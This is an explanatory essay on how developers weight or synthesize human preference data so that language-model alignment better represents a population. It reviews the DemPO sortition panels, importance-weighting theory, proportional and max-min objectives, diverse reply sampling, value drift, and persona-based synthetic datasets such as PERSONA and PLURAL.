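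Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, tested weighting and resampling on translation from English, pairing a language that had tens of millions of training sentences with Romanian, which had 600,000. In one of these pairings, the variance in the size of the training updates was 2.25 with weighting and 0.62 with resampling. Resampling learned faster, but given enough steps the two methods reached the same error on held-out text. Aggressive resampling also made the model overfit the Romanian data, because it saw the same sentences repeatedly. To prevent this, Li and colleagues oversampled heavily at first and then returned to the data's natural proportions. That suits translation, but in preference training it would mean finishing on the skewed mix of raters that the developer set out to correct.

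Sana and colleagues weighted the loss and, to stabilize it, divided each batch's weighted sum by the total weight in that batch. This division weakens the weighting in small batches, and in a batch of one pair the weight cancels out entirely. In the pool of 1,000, with one pair per rater, the small group should have 30% of the influence, but it would get about 27% in batches of 32, 14% in batches of 4, and its original 5% in batches of 1. Their reported step counts imply about 33 pairs per update, so the loss of influence is probably modest, provided the division covered the whole batch. Resampling avoids the problem because every pair it draws has the same weight.

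### A lottery over representative panels

Sana and colleagues' method, Democratic Preference Optimization (DemPO), takes its weights from sortition, the random selection of ordinary people for citizens' assemblies. Organizers start with a pool of volunteers, which usually has too many graduates, for example. They then draw a panel that meets quotas for traits such as age, gender and education. Many panels can meet the quotas, so a selection method amounts to a lottery over panels that gives each volunteer some probability of serving.

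DemPO uses a lottery called LEXIMIN, which Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) designed in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* to make those probabilities as equal as the quotas allow. It makes the smallest probability as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. In nine of the ten real assemblies that Flanigan and colleagues examined, an older algorithm gave some volunteers almost no chance of being chosen. Under LEXIMIN, the volunteer least likely to be chosen in each assembly had between 26% and 65% of the chance they would have had if all volunteers were equally likely to be chosen.

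Eight people volunteer, six younger and two older, for a panel of four that needs two from each group. Both older volunteers serve on every possible panel, and each younger one has a one-in-three chance of serving. Using these probabilities as weights gives each group a total weight of 2, the same result as cell weighting. Survey weights are the inverse of a person's chance of entering the sample, because they correct for that chance. Here the weight is the probability itself, because it measures a rater's chance of being chosen from the pool for a representative panel. With several attributes, the quotas apply to each one separately, so the lottery, like raking, controls only the margins.

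Sana and colleagues set quotas to match US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, and allowed each category's share to differ from its target by up to 10% of that target. The largest panel that could meet every quota had 145 of the 1,394 PRISM raters with usable pairs. The researchers then trained models in two ways. The Hard Panel uses only one panel from the lottery, which leaves 5,737 pairs. The Soft Panel keeps all 1,394 raters and their 57,750 pairs, and weights each rater by $\pi_i$, their probability of selection.

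A short proof connects the two. Let $L_i$ be rater $i$'s average loss, so that the loss for a panel $S$ is $\frac{1}{145}\sum_{i \in S} L_i$. Over many lotteries, rater $i$ is on the panel a fraction $\pi_i$ of the time, so the average Hard Panel loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[\frac{1}{145}\sum_{i \in S} L_i\right] = \frac{1}{145}\sum_i \pi_i L_i$$

Every panel has 145 members, so the probabilities sum to 145 and the right-hand side is the weighted average of the $L_i$, which is the Soft Panel loss. The equality holds for a model with fixed parameters. A model trained on one panel may not match a model trained on the Soft Panel loss, because a single panel has its own quirks. If anything, the equality suggests that the Soft Panel should do better than a typical Hard Panel, since it has the same target and ten times as much data.

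### What the trained models did

The experiment used three of Meta's Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Besides the two panels, Sana and colleagues trained on all PRISM pairs without weights and on US-Rep, the subset of 230 raters that PRISM's creators balanced to represent the United States. They also kept the untrained model for comparison.

The standard for judging the models was a 75-clause constitution for AI behaviour. About 1,000 US adults, recruited to be broadly representative, had proposed and voted on its rules in an earlier project. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause, 3,000 in all. It then ranked the five models' answers to each question five times, with the answers in a new random order each time.

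The table shows how many of its four rivals each model beat per ranking, on average. The passes column shows roughly how many times training went through each dataset.

| Training data | Raters | Pairs | Passes | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.46 |
| US-Rep | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
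| All PRISM, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 |
| No training | – | – | – | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.49 |

In head-to-head comparisons of 8B models, the Soft Panel model beat the unweighted one with probability 0.520 (95% interval 0.506 to 0.534). The Hard Panel model beat the unweighted one with probability 0.618 (0.602 to 0.634) and US-Rep with probability 0.576. Sana and colleagues conclude that demographically representative feedback brings models closer to the values of a representative public.

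The Soft Panel result is the more direct test of weighting, since both models saw the same pairs the same number of times. The gain is small but positive at all three sizes. However, the unweighted model was trained with plain DPO, which gives prolific raters more weight, while the Soft Panel both divides by $N_i$ and applies the selection probabilities. Some or all of the two-point advantage could therefore come from counting each rater equally rather than from demographic weighting. A third run with only the division would have separated the two effects.

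### Why the smaller panel won

The Hard Panel's lead is much larger, and representativeness is a poor explanation for it, because the Hard and Soft losses are the same on average and both use the same lottery. Sana and colleagues suggest that LEXIMIN beat US-Rep because it protects people in scarce groups and treats demographically identical raters alike, but the Soft Panel has both properties and did worse than US-Rep at every size.

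The Hard Panel does not look especially American either. Sana and colleagues matched raters to US demographics without requiring them to live in the US, so a married Christian graduate in Leeds could fill a quota meant for one in Ohio. Only 56 of the 145 panel members came from PRISM's US study, while 27 came from the UK and the rest from elsewhere. If closeness to the American public drove the results, we would expect US-Rep to do best, because it has more raters and draws them from a sample built to match the US census.

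One possible explanation is chance in who was drawn for the panel. Sana and colleagues trained on a single panel, and another 145 people from the same lottery could have produced a better or worse model. The narrow intervals don't reflect this variation, because they come from resampling the judge's rankings of models that are already trained. The agreement across three model sizes doesn't rule out chance either if all three were trained on the same panel.

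Another is repetition. Every model received 3,538 updates, enough for two passes through all the PRISM pairs. To reach the same number with smaller datasets, Sana and colleagues drew pairs with replacement, so the average Hard Panel pair came up about 20 times and the average US-Rep pair about 12 times. At every model size, the ranking of the trained models follows the number of passes. The 1B column is especially suggestive because two passes through all of PRISM barely improved on no training (1.84 against 1.78), while the two small datasets changed the model much more.

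The models' starting point makes this more plausible. Rafailov and colleagues recommend starting DPO from a model already trained on example answers, but Sana and colleagues deliberately started from models without that training, to keep the values in the examples out of the comparison. Such models still have to learn how to answer a question, and extra passes may teach them that regardless of who the raters are.

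Evidence from other training experiments is mixed. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained similar base models to imitate worked solutions, with the number of updates held fixed. One model averaged 39% on hard mathematics and science questions after 32 passes through 1,600 examples, but 17% after a single pass through 51,200, partly because the single-pass model often failed to finish its answers. However, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that fresh examples reduced error on held-out data more than repeated ones did. Both papers concern imitation. For DPO, *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences about advertising in chatbot replies, reports that in one condition accuracy rose from 36.5% to 54.4% over the first two passes, reached 55.8% after the third and then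 stayed flat. If the same held for PRISM, the passes after the third would explain little.

Sana and colleagues did check a related possibility, that the smaller datasets changed the models more. In the 8B model, training on the Hard Panel had moved the parameters 15% further from their starting values than training on the full dataset, and US-Rep had moved them 21% further. They retrained on both for fewer steps, 2,200 and 2,100, so that the changes matched the full dataset's. The ranking stayed the same, and the Hard Panel's score fell only from 2.46 to 2.44. The size of the updates is therefore an unlikely explanation, but this doesn't rule out repetition, because the shortened runs still went through the Hard Panel's pairs more than 12 times and US-Rep's about 7 times.

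The experiment lacks a control model trained for the same number of steps on data from 145 raters drawn at random from the pool, without quotas. If that model also beat the full dataset with a probability near 0.6, the Hard Panel's lead would have little to do with whom it represents. Until someone runs that comparison, this study's evidence for demographic weighting is the Soft Panel's 52 to 48 result.

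### How much the raters' group changes the model

A small effect is what one should expect if the groups mostly agree. With two groups, weighting changes the overall level of support for a reply by

$$(p_1 - q_1)(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the levels of support in each group. The 10-point shift in the pool of 1,000 depended on a 40-point difference in support. With a 5-point difference, the same weights would shift the result by little more than 1 point.

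In experiments presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Ali and colleagues measured how far such differences carry through training. American and German participants each rated five replies to prompts about gender. The researchers then used DPO to train a separate model on each group's ratings, using equal numbers from women and men, from liberals and conservatives, and from white and Black participants. They repeated each comparison with seven base models of 1 to 14 billion parameters.

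| Feedback compared | Difference in ratings | Difference in trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women rated replies more toxic | Women's models 3.5 points less toxic |
| Liberals and conservatives | Liberals rated replies less emotionally aware | Liberals' models 4.9 points more emotionally aware |
| White and Black raters | White raters rated replies less emotionally aware | White raters' models 4.6 points more emotionally aware |

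In each comparison, training on the stricter group's ratings produced the model with the better score, possibly because strict raters save their high marks for the best replies and the model imitates that higher standard. A developer therefore can't assume that giving more weight to a group that finds replies emotionally aware will make the model more emotionally aware. Ratings of one quality also affected only that quality. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings made no significant difference to the model's emotional awareness.

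The differences in ratings are smaller than they may sound. The finding that men rated replies "18% less toxic" is based on an odds ratio of 0.82, according to regression tables in the extended version of the paper, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025). If half of women called a reply toxic, about 45% of men would. For emotional awareness, the odds ratio for conservatives compared with liberals is 1.27, so if half of liberals called a reply emotionally aware, about 56% of conservatives would.

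The differences between models are also close to the most that weighting could do with this data. Each model learned from one group alone, so 4.9 points is the difference between all-liberal and all-conservative feedback. If the effect is proportional to a group's share, raising that share from 5% to 30% would move the model by about 1.2 points. The experiment was also likely to find disagreement, because the researchers varied the replies by telling an uncensored model to answer some prompts as a Republican voter or a believer in patriarchy, and others with a focus on empathy or equality. The shift would probably be smaller in ordinary preference data, where the two replies in a pair often express similar values.

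How the researchers handled disagreement among raters affected toxicity more than who supplied the ratings. Each reply had about three raters on average. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.158 when a majority vote settled each reply's rating and 0.039 when only unanimous ratings counted, although the last method also left less data. The 0.084 gap between individual ratings and majority votes is more than twice the gap between models trained on women's ratings and those trained on men's. Developers have to apply survey weights to individual ratings before any majority vote, because the vote discards the minority's ratings.

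## What weighting people leaves uncorrected

A developer can weight every rater correctly and still train an unrepresentative model. Long training can gradually remove the effect of the weights. Where the public is divided, a model that follows the weighted average may serve only the larger side. Raters can choose only among the replies they see, and earlier training may already have settled most of the model's values.

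### Weights that fade during training

Rater weights work by settling trade-offs between people who disagree, but a network large enough to satisfy every pair in its training data faces no such trade-off. Once the model ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin $m$, the DPO loss on that pair is close to $e^{-m}$, and the weighted loss is

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\ln w)}$$

A weight of 6 therefore has the same effect as subtracting 1.8 from the margin. That is a lot when margins are around 2 and very little once they have grown to 30.

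Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, showed this in practice. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had vanished. Byrd and Lipton also removed images from one class and weighted the other down to compensate, but the finished networks still favoured the class with more images. Penalizing large parameters preserved some of the weights' effect, but its size then depended on the strength of the penalty, which has nothing to do with the population.

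Later theory explains this result and shows that it depends on the loss function. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, formally explained why the weights' effect fades. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) noted that the earlier findings all concerned losses that shrink exponentially as the margin grows, as DPO's does. With a loss that shrinks more slowly, such as one that shrinks polynomially, a weight multiplies the margin instead of shifting it, and its effect can last. *General Loss Functions Lead to (Approximate) Interpolation in High Dimensions* (2023) derived the size of this lasting effect for linear models.

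Weights can still help early in training, before their effect fades. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but needed until step 183 to tell the rare ones apart. With weights, it was learning all four at a similar rate by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training eventually reaches the same solution with or without weights.

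Developers usually stop fine-tuning language models early by these standards. They typically fine-tune BERT, one of the networks Byrd and Lipton tested, for three or four passes, but with the most extreme weights its results took more than 100 passes to settle. Using weights in runs this short is also ordinary practice. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), for example, describes weighting each example answer by its quality over three passes. In *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025), the choice between weighting whole answers and single tokens clearly affected how well a small Gemma model learned mathematics.

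When several people judge the same pair of replies and disagree, no network can satisfy them all, so weights on preference data keep their effect however long training lasts. But most preference datasets have one rater per prompt, so support for the chosen reply is 100% on every pair. The loss then keeps falling as the model raises the odds of the chosen reply, and a large enough network can memorize each choice, whatever its weight. The two passes in Sana and colleagues' weighted run were probably too few for the network to do this. A developer who trains for longer should check accuracy on held-out pairs for each group during training, since the benefit to a small group may peak well before the end.

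### One model for a divided public

Suppose the weights keep their full effect and the data matches the population exactly: 70% of people prefer the faith reply and 30% the secular one. If the two replies start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 0.1, DPO's exact minimum makes the faith reply about 4,800 times likelier. Almost nobody in the minority ever gets the reply they wanted, and there is no composition error left to correct. (With $\beta$ at 1, the odds would be 7 to 3.)

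What the model should do instead depends on the objective. Let each person's satisfaction be 1 if the model gives their preferred reply and 0 if it gives the other:

| Objective | Chance of faith reply | Satisfaction of the 70% | Satisfaction of the 30% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Protect the worst-off group | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Proportional | 70% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.58 |

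Maximizing the average counts every person equally and lets a gain for many outweigh any loss to a few. Survey weights serve this objective because they adjust the sample's average to match the population's.

Methods that protect the worst-off group give priority to the people served least, however few they are. Even a minority of 3% would get the reply it prefers half the time, so the result depends heavily on who defines the groups. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites two such methods from 2024, one by Chakraborty and colleagues and one by Ramesh and colleagues.

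Under proportionality, each view appears in replies in proportion to the number of people who hold it, regardless of how strongly they hold it. The model also has no information about who is asking, so a religious user still gets the secular reply 30% of the time, which is why the average is lower than under majority rule.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, object to max-min training, which maximizes the reward of the worst-off group. People's comparisons show only how much better they think one reply is than another. If everyone in the 30% group valued both replies five points more, they would make the same choices, but the other group would now always be the worse off, and max-min training would give the faith reply every time. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards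 avoid this problem, and they favour the plain average across people.

Group-robust training avoids that objection because it uses each group's loss, which depends only on differences. It repeatedly raises the weight of whichever group has the highest loss. With DPO, however, two groups that directly disagree have equal losses only when the margin is zero, so the best solution leaves the odds where they started, no matter how lopsided earlier training had made them.

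#### What the choices can reveal

Even the average preference is hard to learn from comparisons, because it depends on how strongly people feel. Suppose the 70% choose the faith reply in 80% of comparisons, while the 30% choose the secular reply in 99%. The faith reply wins 56% of the votes. The Bradley–Terry model, on which DPO relies, treats more consistent choices as stronger preferences. It puts the faith reply 1.39 points ahead for the majority and 4.60 points behind for the minority, so the population average favours the *secular* reply by 0.41 points. If everyone had instead chosen the faith reply 56% of the time, the records would look identical with the names removed, but the average would favour the faith reply by 0.25 points.

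Shirali and colleagues prove in general that no method can learn which reply has the highest average reward from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. A consistent rater may just be careful rather than passionate, and if so, comparisons provide even less information about strength of feeling.

With enough anonymous data, DPO ranks replies by how often they beat the alternatives in the dataset, a rule known as the Borda count. This can favour replies that few people really want. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium. Long and short summaries have the highest average reward, but DPO ranks medium first. The ranking can also depend on which alternatives the developer sampled. In another example, raising one reply's share of the alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses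 the order of the other two.

The remedy is to record who made each choice. Shirali and colleagues show that a developer who can match each comparison with another by the same person can estimate the variation between people and correct DPO approximately. PRISM and Community Alignment both identify their raters, so they allow this. An exact correction is much harder. With more than three types of user, any DPO-style loss that reliably finds the best policy has to discard all pairs on which the types disagree, even if every type judges every pair. If two of four types chose the faith reply 70% of the time and the other two chose it 30% of the time, all four would agree on only about 9% of pairs. Developers can keep the rest of the data by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, but they then have to train and store all of those models.

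#### Proportional replies without group labels

Kim and colleagues aim for proportionality without knowing anything about the raters. Their method compares each reply with every other reply and takes the lowest share of raters who chose it in any of these comparisons. At most that share of people could like the reply best. The model then gives replies in proportion to these upper limits.

With only the faith and secular replies, the limits are 70% and 30%, and the result is exactly proportional. Now add a balanced reply that everyone ranks second:

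| Reply | Ranked first by | Lowest share against any rival | Chance in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faith | 70% | 70% | 54% |
| Secular | 30% | 30% | 23% |
| Balanced | 0% | 30% | 23% |

The balanced reply gets 23% although it is nobody's favourite, because the comparisons can't rule out that the 30% who chose it over the faith reply like it best. Whether that is a flaw is debatable. If both groups value the balanced reply at 0.8, always giving it would produce the highest average and be best for the worst-off group, whereas exact proportionality would never give it.

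Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 3-billion-parameter model. They measured proportionality by dividing each view's share of the replies by its share of the population and taking the lowest ratio, so 1 is perfect. On simulated votes about favourite colours, the method scored 0.088 and DPO scored 0.000, but raters preferred the new model's answers to the original model's only 62% of the time, compared with 86% for DPO. On more realistic prompts, with GPT-4.1 simulating people who wanted different styles of answer, proportionality rose from 0.38 to 0.50 and the win rate hardly changed (84.0% against 84.8%). When the simulated groups differed in the level of expertise they wanted, proportionality barely improved, from 0.13 to 0.14. Some trade-off is unavoidable, because Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee even weak proportionality and also always choose a reply that beats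 every other by majority vote.

### Replies that raters never saw

If a religious rater compares two replies to "I'm struggling with a loss" and both are secular, the rater can only pick the better-written one, so giving that rater a weight of 6 amplifies a preference about style.

Zhang and colleagues had 21 models answer everyday prompts and found that the English answers clustered around secular values and self-expression, matching only 41% of the human preferences in their five-country survey. When they sampled four replies from one model in the usual way, at least one reply expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases on average, and at least one emphasized economic and physical security in 30%. Adding randomness to the choice of words did not reliably help.

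Zhang and colleagues then asked a model to write all four replies at once and to represent diverse values in them. Traditional values now appeared in 60% of sets and security in 53%, although the instruction named neither. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely.

To see how this affects training, they took prompts from PRISM and prepared three sets of replies: ordinary samples from one Llama model, deliberately varied samples from the same model, and PRISM's original replies from 21 models. A judge based on GPT-4o then chose the reply in each pair that better matched one target value, such as traditional values. They tried to steer two Llama models toward that value with four methods, including supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and measured how often the judge preferred the new model's answers to the original's.

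With ordinary candidates, whether from one model or 21, win rates after fine-tuning stayed close to the 50% expected by chance. With varied candidates, win rates rose to about 70 to 90%. This held for all four target values, including the secular values the models already favoured.

The labels in this experiment came from a single point of view, which is equivalent to giving one group all the weight. If even that barely moves the model, raising the group's share from 5% to 30% will not either. The result covers only two broad dimensions of values, and ordinary samples may vary enough on other preferences for a model to learn them. On 120 hand-labelled comparisons, the judge was right 86% of the time about secular and traditional values and 78% about self-expression and security. Because the same judge labelled the data and scored the models, the win rates are evidence that varied candidates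 make a value learnable, but not that people who hold the value would like the result.

Varying the replies also shifts some of the problem to the model that writes them. A religious rater may find the model's traditional reply a caricature and choose the secular one. For the first turn of each conversation in Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues showed raters three varied replies and one ordinary one, so raters could at least reject the varied replies by choosing the ordinary one.

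### Values set before the raters arrive

The narrow range of replies reflects what models learn before preference training begins. *Value Drifts* followed Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters through the later stages of training, using 550 questions on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o classified the models' answers as supporting, opposing or neutral.

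Supervised fine-tuning changed these stances quickly, and the direction depended on the examples. Training on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations that are mostly neutral on such topics, raised one Llama model's probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points. Nearly all of that increase came in the first tenth of the run. Training on Alpaca, a set of model-written examples that mostly take a supportive stance, instead raised the same model's support by 15 points. Neither dataset's creators were trying to teach opinions about immigration.

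Preference training on UltraFeedback, a popular dataset, then had less effect. Across three topics, DPO changed the probability of any stance by at most 13 points. But another method, SimPO, raised support for action on climate change by 27 points, so the researchers understate the effect a little when they call such changes minimal.

Pairs of replies with opposite stances could move the models much further, but the result depended on the algorithm and the starting point. DPO raised a Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points when the preferred replies supported it. The model had rarely opposed immigration before, and DPO moved it only part of the way when the preferred replies took that stance. PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that penalizes departures from the starting model, left the model's stance almost unchanged in both cases. Developers trying to correct the under-representation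 of a view usually face the harder case, since the starting model is likely to express that view rarely too.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports similar evidence from a much larger system. Researchers gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, and the resulting models closely resembled the finished products on a range of safety tests. The tests covered behavior such as cheating and unsafe answers, not political or religious values, and the researchers caution against extending the finding to other model families.

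Some differences originate in pretraining, before preference data is used. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* describes two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preference data. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom".

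### Weighting text whose authors are unknown

It would make sense, then, to correct the earlier data too, but without information about who wrote it, a developer has to weight the text itself.

Developers already weight text by its kind. Dropping a document gives it a weight of 0, and changing the mix of sources gives every document in a source the same weight, as *DataFlex* (2026) points out. For example, one optimized mix in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) cut mathematics from 58% to 13% of the fine-tuning data and raised safety examples from 5% to 25%. That mix was meant to improve performance, but a developer could use the same tools to give more weight to a language, a country's websites or a period. Language is at least loosely related to values, since some of the models Zhang and colleagues tested gave more traditional and security-minded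 answers in Hindi than in English.

Another possibility is to weight the views in the text and leave the authors out of it. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used language models to classify documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Their samples covered four training stages of OLMo 3, a model with openly published training data:

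| Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Later pretraining, on filtered text | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

Across eight policy issues, the stances in the training data correlated strongly with those of the models (0.88). The correlation covers only a few models and issues, and Ceron and colleagues did not test whether changing the data would change the models' stances. On a test set of news articles, the classifier found 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger.

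Weighting by viewpoint would correct the mix of views directly, without using age or ethnicity as proxies. But it requires a target share for each view, which would have to come from opinion surveys. Equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents would represent the public only if the public were evenly split. Documents that take a side also contain facts, so weighting them could change the model's factual knowledge as well as its leanings.

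Visible traits may also be the wrong thing to weight. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that removing fine-tuning examples with an undesirable trait often does surprisingly little to remove the trait from the model. Removing an example is the same as giving it a weight of 0, and if that can fail, milder weights may fail too.

Weights can only amplify text that exists. Ceron and colleagues' sample of the fine-tuning data contains 3,289 left-leaning documents and 523 right-leaning ones. Balancing the two groups would take a weight of 6.3 on each right-leaning document, which would cut the effective sample size of the political documents from 3,812 to about 1,800. The model would still be learning right-leaning politics from the same 523 documents.

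## Generating synthetic preference data for under-represented groups

Unlike reweighting, a generator can add data that nobody collected, such as extra right-leaning documents or preference pairs for Kenyans who never took part. Methods differ mainly in how much of the data comes from real people rather than the generator.

| Starting point | What comes from real people | What the generator invents | What comes out |
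|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic persona | Census traits such as age and occupation | Lifestyle, replies and preferences | Pairs of a generic and a tailored reply |
| Large persona collection | Web text | The persona and everything it wants | Short profiles that can seed any kind of data |
| Survey questions | The questions | More questions and all the answers | Questions with a country's supposed answers |
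| A culture's survey answers | The questions and one answer per culture | Reasons and dialogue | Opinions attributed to a culture |
| One respondent's survey answers | The person's traits and answers | Situations, replies and reasons | Preference pairs for that person |

### Profiles without recorded opinions

Preference data can also be generated without profiles. In *Beyond the Binary* (2024), Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues had Llama 3 70B judge each preference pair ten times and used the split to estimate how much people would disagree. If seven of the ten judgments favour one reply, the pair gets a margin of |7 − 5|/5, or 0.4, while a unanimous verdict gets 1. Training pushes the two replies' scores further apart when the margin is larger. With these margins, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and annotators' estimates of how people would vote rose from 0.47 to 0.66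 on 25 test pairs from PRISM. But ten answers from one model measure that model's uncertainty, which may not match disagreement among people, and they don't show who disagrees. Padmakumar and colleagues warn that synthetic judgments may misrepresent populations.

Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *PERSONA*, attached each preference to a profile. They started with individual records from a US Census Bureau survey, added personality scores, and had GPT-4 fill in details such as lifestyle, which gave them 1,586 personas. GPT-4 then answered questions from PRISM without seeing a profile and rewrote each answer to suit a persona. The researchers assumed that the persona would always prefer the rewrite. This produced 317,200 pairs, 200 for each persona. If a devout persona asks how to cope with a loss, GPT-4 might add a suggestion to pray, and the dataset would record this as the preferred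 reply even though no devout person had seen either version.

When GPT-4 played the personas, it chose the rewrites 96% of the time, which is unsurprising because GPT-4 had written them for that purpose. The researchers also asked 80 people to imitate 20 of the personas. GPT-4's choices mostly agreed with theirs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.6 to 0.8 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). This shows that GPT-4 and the participants have similar ideas of what such a person would want, but the agreement could come from a shared stereotype as easily as from an accurate picture.

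Adding detail to the personas doesn't solve this. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) sorts personas into tiers, from basic census fields through attributes such as income and political affiliation to free-form descriptions, and notes that the model writes more of the content at each step. A more detailed persona therefore seems more like a real person, even though a smaller share of its content is evidence about real people.

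Chan, Wang and colleagues (2024) built the largest collection of personas, PersonaHub, from web text. In *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, they showed a model web pages and asked it who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike them. To find people who are less visible online, they then asked it who might be close to each persona. For example, a nurse at a children's hospital led to a sick child. After removing near-duplicates, they had just over a billion personas, each one or two sentences long.

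The one billion personas in Persona Hub are equivalent in number to about 13% of the world's population, but they are not a representative sample of it, because the mix depends on what is on the web. Chan and colleagues wanted variety for tasks such as writing mathematics problems, where this hardly matters, since a problem written for a nurse has the same answer whatever nurses believe. But to generate preference data, the model has to infer the nurse's values from her job.

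Persona collections built from census statistics have a more realistic mix of people, but the personas still lack opinions. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) uses one of these collections, Nemotron-Personas-USA, and treats its attributes as background for simulated conversations, not as people's true preferences. Many researchers pay less attention to whom their personas represent. Of the 63 persona studies reviewed in *Whose Personae?* (2025), 43% targeted an undifferentiated "general population" and only 35% explicitly discussed representativeness.

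### Starting from a values survey

Surveys ask about values directly, whereas ordinary ratings of chatbot replies also reflect many other considerations. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) found that only 11.4% of users' explanations for preferring one reply to another explicitly mentioned agreement with their values. This share did not rise steadily as the values expressed in the two replies grew further apart.

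Xu, Leng and colleagues, in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024), generated training data from the World Values Survey's questions without using its answers. They expanded 260 of the questions into about 13,000 and had Llama 3 8B answer them, first with no country specified and then as a person from each of 18 countries. They kept the country-specific answers that differed from the default, which left 62,127 training examples, or about 27% of the country-specific answers. Training on them improved the match with each country's most common survey answers only slightly, from 66.2 to 67.3 on a 100-point scale. The selection may also encourage caricature. For Kenya, for example, it discards every question on which the model's answer as a Kenyan matched its default answer, so the training data shows Kenyans only where they supposedly differ.

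In *CulturePark*, Li, Teney and colleagues (2024) supplied recorded answers as well. They gave GPT-3.5 a survey question with a culture's attitude to it and had it write a conversation between Lily, an English-speaking character, and a delegate such as Abdul, who represents Arabic culture. GPT-4 extracted the delegates' opinions, and 41,000 examples remained after filtering. Without the recorded attitudes, Abdul's opinions contradicted those of Arabic people, although Agarwal and colleagues describe the method as relying only on survey questions. *CultureLLM* (2024) leaves less to the generator, which rewords the question but keeps the culture's recorded answer.

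Bare survey answers make poor training data. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) found that training on the World Values Survey alone can make a model's portrayals of different cultures more alike and interfere with its factual knowledge. Adding stories about everyday situations made the portrayals more distinct. CulturePark and CultureLLM use one answer to represent a whole culture, which hides any disagreement within it.

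### How PLURAL turns answers into preference pairs

Agarwal and colleagues' PLURAL dataset addresses both problems by turning individuals' survey answers into everyday situations. It draws on nationally representative samples from the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 156,658 people in 92 countries.

The researchers first sorted the survey's 59 groups of questions, keeping those about how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing, such as whether children should learn obedience. They dropped questions about the state of the world, such as whether elections are fair, and about personal beliefs and practices, such as belief in God or attendance at religious services. Two researchers sorted the groups independently and agreed on about 80% of them, and 41 groups remained after a further review. The filter makes sense for a model that gives advice, but it removes the most direct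 evidence of who would want the faith reply.

They then drew 100 respondents from each of 20 countries to match the national mix of sex, age and education. In simulations, 100 people were enough to reproduce this mix closely. But 100 people are too few to estimate opinions precisely, since the margin of error is about 10 percentage points when the true figure is near 50%.

For each respondent and question group, Agarwal and colleagues gave a model the person's demographic profile, the questions and the answers. They chose the model at random from GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The model wrote five preference pairs, which they call triplets because they include the prompt. They then used another prompt to expand each short reply into a full one that was meant to be convincing. Five triplets for each of 41 question groups and 2,000 people should make 410,000. The researchers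 report about 500,000, but the training sets for individual countries, which have 17,400 to 18,884 triplets after filtering and a 5% hold-out, fit the lower figure better.

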